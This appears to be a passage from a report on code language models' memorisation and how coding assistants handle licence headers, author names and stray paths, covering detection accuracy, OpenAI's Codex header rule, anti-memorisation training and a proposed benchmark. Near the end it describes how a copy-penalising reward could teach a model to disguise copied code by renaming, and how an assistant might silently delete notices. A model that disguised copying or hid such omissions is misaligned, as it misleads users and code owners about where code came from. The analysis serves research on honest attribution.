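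The researchers tested the method on fragments cut from known files, and in half of the tests they replaced some of the names. They scored each search by the reciprocal of the true source's rank, so first place earns 1 and second place 0.5. The table gives the average scores, as percentages, for a collection of 100,000 files. OLMoTrace is an existing tool that looks for exact matches. Its column covers only the test with replaced names.

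| Length of fragment | HybridSourceTracker | Fingerprinting alone | OLMoTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 10.5% | 20.4% | 26.1% |
| 30 tokens | 68.9% | 68.3% | 39.2% |
| 60 tokens | 89.6% | 84.2% | 44.3% |
| 480 tokens | 99.3% | 97.8% | 67.3% |

Sixty tokens is about six lines of code, so the method works well on a short function but poorly on a single line. Once the index was built, comparing 100 candidates took about 0.3 milliseconds, and the researchers estimate that the database could search billions of files in under a second. Most of the work is converting the whole training set beforehand.

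Real outputs would be harder to trace than these fragments, which all came from files in the index and so always had a correct match. The search returns its closest candidates even when the code is new, and the test didn't measure how often a user would mistake one of them for the source. A model may also change much more than a few names.

The method also requires access to the training data. StarCoder2's dataset records the repository and detected licences of each file, so a match could lead directly to an author. For Claude or ChatGPT, only the companies that train them could build the index.

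### What text matching misses

Small edits can defeat a text search. If a model copies 60 tokens and changes the thirtieth, the longest exact match is only 30 tokens. Fingerprinting still works after scattered changes like this, but not after a thorough rewrite.

This mattered in a March 2026 dispute over chardet, a Python library that identifies text encodings. The maintainer released a version rewritten with an AI agent and changed the licence from the copyleft LGPL to MIT. The original author objected, and the maintainer replied that JPlag, a plagiarism detector, had found at most 1.29% similarity with the previous version.

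In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) gave three agents the full source of six copyleft projects and asked for ground-up rewrites, three times for each combination of agent and project. Although the agents had access to the original every time, 42 of the 54 results had a JPlag similarity below 25%, and six were below 5%. The scores also varied by chance. In 7 of the 18 combinations, identical instructions produced scores both above and below 25%.

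The researchers also looked for subtler traces, such as the libraries a program loads and its distinctive constants. The rewrites kept about half of these, far more than unrelated programs shared with the original. But independent programs written for the same task often shared just as many, so these traces couldn't identify the rewrites either.

An index may not include the code's source, because the source is private, deleted, hosted elsewhere or too recent. Or the index may contain only a copy with the wrong name or licence, and a match could then mislead a programmer as badly as V. Petkov's notice on the Quake function did.

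### How many alarms would be right

Even a good detector would give mostly false alarms if recalled code is rare. Suppose it catches a share t of recalled outputs and wrongly flags a share f of the others. If a share p of all outputs is recalled, the proportion of its alarms that are right is

t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p)).

The best language-model judge in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* had t = 68% and f = 1%. The table applies those rates to 10,000 outputs. Its last row uses the recitation frequency from GitHub's 2021 study of Copilot.

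| Recalled outputs | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 | 99 | 41% |
| 0.3% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 0.009% | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% |

If an assistant added an author's name every time the detector raised an alarm, most of those names would be wrong in all three cases. When 0.3% of outputs are recalled, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.2% for half of the alarms to be right, assuming the detector missed no more recalled code than before.

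Live detection would be harder than in this test, because the judge was given the original function along with the generated one, while an assistant would first have to find the original. The judge's success also depended on its prompt. With other prompts, the same model caught as little as 37% of the matches at the same false positive rate.

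## How assistants should be trained to handle these traces

Developers can't yet build an assistant that reliably recognises recalled code, but they can choose whether it leaves notices out, reproduces them, or reports them to the user. OpenAI has tried leaving them out in some versions of its coding agent, Codex.

### OpenAI's rule against headers

Several versions of Codex's *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request, include the rule "NEVER add copyright or license headers unless specifically requested." OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex on 16 April 2025 (Willison, *openai/codex*, 2025), and the rule was in the company's repository by 24 April. At that time, the prompt also included an instruction to check finished work for headers the model had added by accident and remove them.

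OpenAI writes different prompts for different models, and only some of them contain the rule.

| Prompt | Rule against adding headers |
|---|---|
| First version of Codex in the Rust language, April 2025 | Yes, plus the instruction to remove accidental ones |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes |
| GPT-5-Codex | No |
| GPT-5.1-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | No |
| GPT-5.5 | No |

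The 2025 rule against adding copyright headers was still in the GPT-5.1 prompt in Codex release 0.152.0, according to Tech Dev Notes, a site that copies the files from each release. That release is one minor version before 0.153.1, which *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) dates to 3 September 2026. *Prompt Engineering*, a chapter on how Codex works, reports that the default prompt built into the program contains the same rule.

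The rule's absence from a prompt doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI wants headers. The GPT-5-Codex prompt that Tech Dev Notes copied has 69 lines, compared with 332 for GPT-5.1. OpenAI may have cut the rule to save space, or because it had trained the specialised coding models to follow it without being told.

In the OCaml case, the rule may or may not have applied to the part that Codex wrote. Reymont called the model ChatGPT 5, which could mean the general model or GPT-5-Codex.

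### The case for each policy

The best argument for leaving licence headers out is that a header is a legal statement, and a model writing new code rarely has grounds to make one. It doesn't know who will own the file or which terms the owner wants. A user who wants a header can ask for one or add it in seconds.

If a model has memorized a GPL function, telling it to leave out the licence header doesn't prevent the copying. The user gets the same function with less warning. The GPT-5.1 prompt also tells the model not to add comments inside the code unless someone asks. That can remove comments that are another sign of copying, which the *LiCoEval* standard depends on.

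Defenders of the rule can reply that a wrong notice misleads people more than a missing one. Copilot's Quake function, for example, would not have given readers false information if it had appeared without V. Petkov's notice.

Both sides are right about some files. Suppose, as in the earlier made-up example about missing notices, that 5% of files contain copied code and the model puts stray notices on 10% of those files and 2% of the others. In 10,000 files, 50 stray notices would be above copied code and 190 above other code. A ban would remove all 240, preventing 190 misleading notices but losing 50 useful warnings. The other 450 files with copied code would have no notice under either policy.

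*Reproducing notices* makes mistakes easier to correct, because a reviewer can see a wrong name and delete it but can't see a name that the assistant left out. Shinwell's name, for example, prompted the reviewers to ask where the code had come from. Most licences also require the notice to be reproduced when the code really is a copy. But many users don't review headers, and a false one can spread to every project that copies the file.

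With *flagging*, the assistant leaves the doubtful notice out of the code and reports it in its message to the user. In the example, this would keep all 50 useful warnings without putting 240 unsupported notices into files. The user would have to investigate 240 files, about one in five of which would contain copied code. That rate is reasonable for a project that is strict about licences, but probably too low for someone writing a quick script.

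If models add notices purely by habit, flagging them won't help the user find copied code. The assistant should still report the name, because the user needs to know if a draft credited a real person without any basis.

Stray notices are much easier to flag than recalled code, where a flag would often be a false alarm. A program can scan the finished changes for copyright lines, email addresses and home directories, then search the session's files for the same text. If a name doesn't appear in anything the user supplied or the agent opened, the assistant has a concrete reason to mention it. Training the model never to write stray notices would disable this check, because it depends on them appearing in the draft.

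By default, an assistant should probably preserve notices on existing code, follow the project's practice for new files, and flag any name or path it can't explain.

### Four cases

#### The project's own header on a new file

If every file in a project starts with the same Apache notice, the assistant should add that notice to any new module a user asks for. Some projects automatically reject files without one, and a missing header would make the new file's licence terms less clear.

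Codex's rule allows licence headers if the project has asked for them, since the GPT-5.1 prompt lets a project override the coding guidelines in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for agents. Without a written instruction, the model is supposed to leave headers out, even if the project uses them everywhere. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt that has no rule about headers and tells the model to follow the codebase's conventions, which favours adding them in such a project. An assistant could therefore handle the same project differently after a change of model.

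The assistant should copy only the parts of the header that apply to the whole project. These usually include the licence terms and a collective owner, such as "The Example Project Authors", but not an individual's name or the year from an older file. If the project requires an individual's name, the assistant should ask whose name to use. A short note to the user is enough, such as "I added the project's standard Apache header to the new file."

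An assistant that followed this rule might have avoided the problem in the OCaml case. If the agent took Shinwell's name from a neighbouring file in the original compiler, it should have copied the licence text and left out the name.

#### Somebody else's header on a file being edited or copied

When an assistant edits a third-party file, it should keep the existing licence header word for word at the top and put any new copyright line below it. If the licence requires a note about changes, as Apache's does, the assistant should add one. It needn't mention an unchanged header after every small edit.

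Copying only part of a file is harder, because the function may be hundreds of lines below the header. The assistant should put the original notice above the copied function, or in the project's file of third-party notices, and record where the function came from. It could tell the user, "I copied parse_date from vendor/dates.c, which is under the MIT licence, and kept the author's notice above it." If the licence might conflict with the project's terms, the assistant should tell the user before copying and offer to write the function another way.

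The instruction in the April 2025 prompt to remove accidental headers was risky for copied files. Git, the program that records changes to a project, marks every line of a newly copied file as new, including its header. An agent checking its changes could mistake a required notice for one it had added by accident and delete it. In the United States, intentionally removing a notice from an existing copy can also raise the section 1202 problem.

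OpenAI recognises part of this risk in its safety documentation for GPT-5.2-Codex, where it lists "use of code with license restrictions" among the dangers of giving the agent internet access and tells users to review the output carefully. That review would be much easier if the agent always reported what it had copied.

A user may also ask the assistant to delete a third-party notice. This can be legitimate, for example if the user owns the code or has bought a different licence. The assistant should point out the condition attached to the notice and ask whether one of these exceptions applies.

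#### A real person's name with no known source

If an assistant's draft credits a developer whose name does not appear in the request or in any file the assistant opened, it should leave the name out of the file and tell the user about it. Keeping the name would make a claim about a real person that the assistant couldn't support, and deleting it without comment would deprive the user of a possible clue to where the code came from.

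The message should also avoid accusing anyone of copying, because the name may come from habit. In the OCaml case, an assistant could have written:

> I removed an author line from three of the new files. My draft credited Mark Shinwell of Jane Street, but you didn't ask for that, and the name isn't in any file I opened. The name may come from my training data, and I don't know whether any of the code does too. Shinwell has worked on OxCaml, which already has this feature, so I suggest comparing these files with OxCaml's version before you submit them. I can do a first comparison if you like.

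Reymont learns from the message which name appeared, what the assistant has checked and what to compare. If the session logs showed that the name came from an OxCaml file, the assistant should say so and treat the code as a possible copy.

If the assistant has internet access, it should search the web before sending the message. Finding nothing wouldn't prove that the model invented the name, since the code may never have been public. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* notes that training data increasingly comes from users' coding sessions. A name from private code could identify someone who never published that code, so the assistant should tell only the user and keep the name out of public messages.

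#### A path from another machine

A path such as /home/alice/render/src/mesh.c is usually a bug as well as a trace, because the directory won't exist on the user's computer. The assistant should replace it with a path relative to the project or a setting the user can change.

What the assistant should tell the user depends on where the path came from. If the path belongs to the sandbox, like ChatGPT's /mnt/data, the assistant can fix it without comment. If it appears in a file that the user supplied, the assistant need only mention the change briefly. If it points to a stranger's home directory and has no known source, the assistant should tell the user, for example, "My draft contained a path to a project called render on someone else's computer. I replaced it, but I don't know where it came from." The user can then look for a public project with that name and layout.

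Paths are also easy to miss because they occur in tests, build settings and error messages as well as at the top of files. A scan for copyright lines alone would miss most of them.

### Training a model to recall less

Developers can also train a model to recall less code in the first place. The most established method is *deduplication*, which removes repeated text from the training data. Lee and colleagues showed in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that removing duplicates made models produce memorized text about ten times less often. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues reported that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about a thousand times as often as a passage that appeared once.

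Deduplication reduces copying, but deleting only duplicate files leaves most repeated licence notices in place. Deleting repeated passages removes nearly all of them, but has the same drawback as a header filter.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* suggests *semantic deduplication* to reduce functional memorization as well, but did not test it. This would remove functions that are close in meaning even if they are written differently. Developers would have to be careful, because models also learn to use a technique in new programs by seeing it written in many ways.

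Another method changes the training loss. Hans and colleagues introduced the *goldfish loss* in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024). It ignores some tokens in every passage:

L = −(1/|G|) ∑ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where G is the set of tokens that count and the sum runs over G. In one version, the method drops about a quarter of the tokens. It chooses them according to the tokens just before them, so it drops the same ones each time an identical passage appears. If it chose at random each time, the model could learn a missing token from another copy.

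To test the method, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 100 times on each of 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss.

Skipping some tokens in training makes exact copying much less likely, but the model can still produce near-copies. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.999 to each of the 150 tokens it trained on in a 200-token passage, and 0.9 to each of the 50 it didn't. The chance of reproducing the whole passage exactly is 0.999¹⁵⁰ × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.004, compared with 0.82 if it had trained on every token. But it would get only about five tokens wrong on average, so the result would still be a close copy of the program, and a search for long exact matches might miss it.

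The method could also damage notices. If it always drops part of a developer's surname in the same header, the model may learn that a name belongs there without learning the right one, which would make it more likely to invent one.

### Training a model to prefer other wording

After the main training, developers can also train a model to copy less. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer paraphrases of passages they had memorized. The researchers gave each model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and compared the next 32 tokens it produced with the original. They kept the 16,000 passages that the model reproduced most closely and had a larger model paraphrase them.

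They then trained the model on each pair with a standard method for learning preferences. The loss is

−log σ(β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β log[π(x)/π₀(x)]),

where x is the memorized passage, y is the paraphrase, π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the model before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls when the paraphrase becomes more likely relative to the original.

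The table shows the results for Tulu 3, an instruction-trained model with 8 billion parameters. The web column is the percentage of test snippets that the model continued with more than half of the original text. The writing column is the percentage of long word sequences in its stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile dataset. For quotations, the researchers asked the model for the openings of public-domain books and poems.

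| Version | Web text copied | Overlap in creative writing | Quotations recalled on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Original model, told not to copy | 16.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| Trained with ParaPO | 15.7% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| ParaPO with a copying switch, set to "no" | 7.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| ParaPO with a copying switch, set to "yes" | 16.1% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

The last two rows show the same model with either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" in its system prompt. To teach it the difference, the researchers reversed the preferred text for half of the training pairs. They also mixed in ordinary preference data to preserve its other abilities, but the "No" setting still lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 32.8 to 23.9.

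The switch shows that ParaPO mostly hides memorized text. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model still has the passages memorized and learns when not to produce them. ParaPO reduced overlap in runs of 11 words but barely changed overlap in runs of five. The researchers think the model learns to depart from a memorized passage after writing a good part of it.

Paraphrasing may be good enough for a story, where the author often wants to protect the exact wording. For code, it can be the worst outcome, because a reworded GPL function may still derive from the original but is harder to find with a text search. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address copying content in different words. They tested it only on prose and on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

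Training a model to prefer a different function to a copied one, as the Meta and Imperial College researchers did with OLMo, can reduce copying of logic, but rewarding only new wording mostly disguises the copying.

Licence notices need an exemption from any such training. A paraphrased MIT licence may not have the same legal effect, and an assistant that copies an MIT-licensed file must keep the notice as it is. The fall in quotations from 28.0% to 5.5% suggests that general training against copying could also make assistants less able to copy notices exactly. Assistants need to reproduce notices from files they have opened, even if developers discourage them from reciting notices from memory.

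### Training a model to report its sources

Some methods try to make models name their sources. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick and colleagues at DeepMind used human ratings to train a model to answer questions and support its answers with quotations from web pages it had found. On a set of factual questions, raters judged 80% of the answers good and supported by the quotation. This rose to 90% when the model declined to answer the third of the questions it was least certain about.

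This method reports sources that support an answer, but a web page that contains the same code may have nothing to do with how the model learned it. The option to decline is still useful, because an assistant that admits it has no source is better than one that cites the most common licence.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa and colleagues trained a model to cite its training data. They attached an identifier to each document and later trained the model to give that identifier with its answer. They report that this can work with little harm to the model's predictions, but they tested it on a small model and artificial biographies, which are much easier to attribute than code that thousands of projects share.

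Developers could put the repository name and licence after each code file in the training data, as well as before it. This would train the model to predict the source from the code. The prediction might still be a guess, so an assistant would have to check the repository before naming it to the user. Without that check, rewarding citations would encourage ones that merely look right.

Code referencing reports copying if it links the user to the matching code. If it only blocks matching text, the effect is less clear. In 2023, Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped a model from producing any exact run of words from its training data, but found that it still produced near-copies with small changes. They concluded that this kind of protection gives a false sense of privacy.

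Penalizing a model in training when a search finds copied code could make the problem worse. Suppose the model earns one point for working code but loses it if the search finds a match. It could keep the point by writing something original or by changing a few names in the copied code. Changing names is often easier, so training would tend to teach the model to disguise what it copies.

A better reward would penalise only matches that the assistant fails to report. Code copied with a suitable licence and an accurate notice should receive the same reward as original code, because even a small penalty for honest reporting would give the model more reason to disguise copying. False reports would also need a penalty, or the model could flag everything without losing reward. Developers should then test the model with a looser search that they didn't use in training, to see whether copying has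 fallen or has only become harder to find.

The easiest behaviour to train is probably how an agent treats files it has opened. The session log records exactly what the agent read and wrote, so a program can check whether a required notice survived. Developers could create thousands of such tasks without working out what the model has memorised.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

Both companies publish general principles for their models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, with a "chain of command" for settling conflicts between them. OpenAI calls it a formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

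thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Respect Creators and Their Rights" among the platform rules in the February 2025 version of the *Model Spec*. Platform rules take priority over instructions from users and from businesses that build on OpenAI's models. A request to strip a stranger's licence from copied code could therefore conflict with a rule that the user can't override. The *Model Spec* also treats some omissions as dishonest. By default, the assistant shouldn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change what the user understands.

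In the January 2026 constitution it uses to train Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to care about creators' rights and not help infringe them, while recognising that most uses of existing works, such as analysis and brief quotation, can be legitimate. It also sets demanding standards of honesty, which include volunteering information a user would probably want, being open about what Claude did and didn't do, and expressing only as much confidence as Claude has.

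These principles favour flagging over silent deletion. A user about to submit code would want to know that the model had credited a stranger in the draft, and leaving this out could give the false impression that the code was certainly new. The principles also count against a confident claim of copying based on a name alone. But they are too general to settle practical details, such as whether to add a project's usual header without being asked. Codex's rule is much more specific, but it covers only what the model adds and doesn't require the model to report a name it has left out.

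### A proposal for testing assistants

No published benchmark appears to measure how assistants handle notices. To build one, researchers could create small software projects with invented developers, companies and licence notices, so that the right treatment of each notice is known in advance. They would then give the assistant ordinary programming tasks without mentioning notices.

The tasks would cover the four cases. In some, the assistant would add a file to a project with a standard header. In others, it would edit a third-party file or move a function out of one. For unexplained names and paths, the researchers would insert a trace into the assistant's unfinished draft and ask it to continue. This is possible with open models and some commercial ones. They could also train an open model on files with planted names and wait for the names to appear, which would be slower but more realistic.

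A further group of tasks would contain nothing suspicious, only common algorithms and standard library calls. The benchmark would report four numbers:

- *Correct retention* is the share of required notices that survive with their exact wording and stay with the right code.
- *Correct flags* is the share of unexplained names and paths that the assistant reports accurately, without claiming to know that the code is copied.
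- *False alarms* is the share of clean tasks in which the assistant warns about a source anyway.
- *Silent deletion* is the share of all planted notices, names and paths that disappear without any mention to the user.

A program could score retention and deletion by comparing files, but people would have to judge whether some of the flags are specific enough to be useful. "Please check the licence", for example, is too vague. A flag should count only if it appears where a reviewer will see it, such as in the pull request description, and not if it is buried in a long session log.

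The numbers should stay separate, because an assistant can score perfectly on some of them with a bad policy.

| What the assistant does | Correct retention | Correct flags | False alarms | Silent deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes every trace without comment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Keeps every trace without comment | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keeps every trace and adds a detailed warning to every task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
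| Handles every case correctly | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Harmless fixes, such as replacing a sandbox path, would not count as silent deletions, and neither would removing a notice because an owner of the code asked for its removal. The benchmark should include a few of these cases so that assistants don't learn to preserve every line that looks like a legal notice.

Measuring rare false alarms would take several hundred clean tasks. If an assistant raised none in 300 independent tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence. Each task should also be run several times, since the same model may keep a notice in one attempt and drop it in the next.

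Researchers could use the benchmark to test Codex's rule against adding headers by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it. If the rule reduced stray names in new files and the model kept existing notices in copied files just as often, OpenAI would have good reason to keep the rule. If the model also began to drop notices from copied files, OpenAI could reword the rule to protect them and run the test again.
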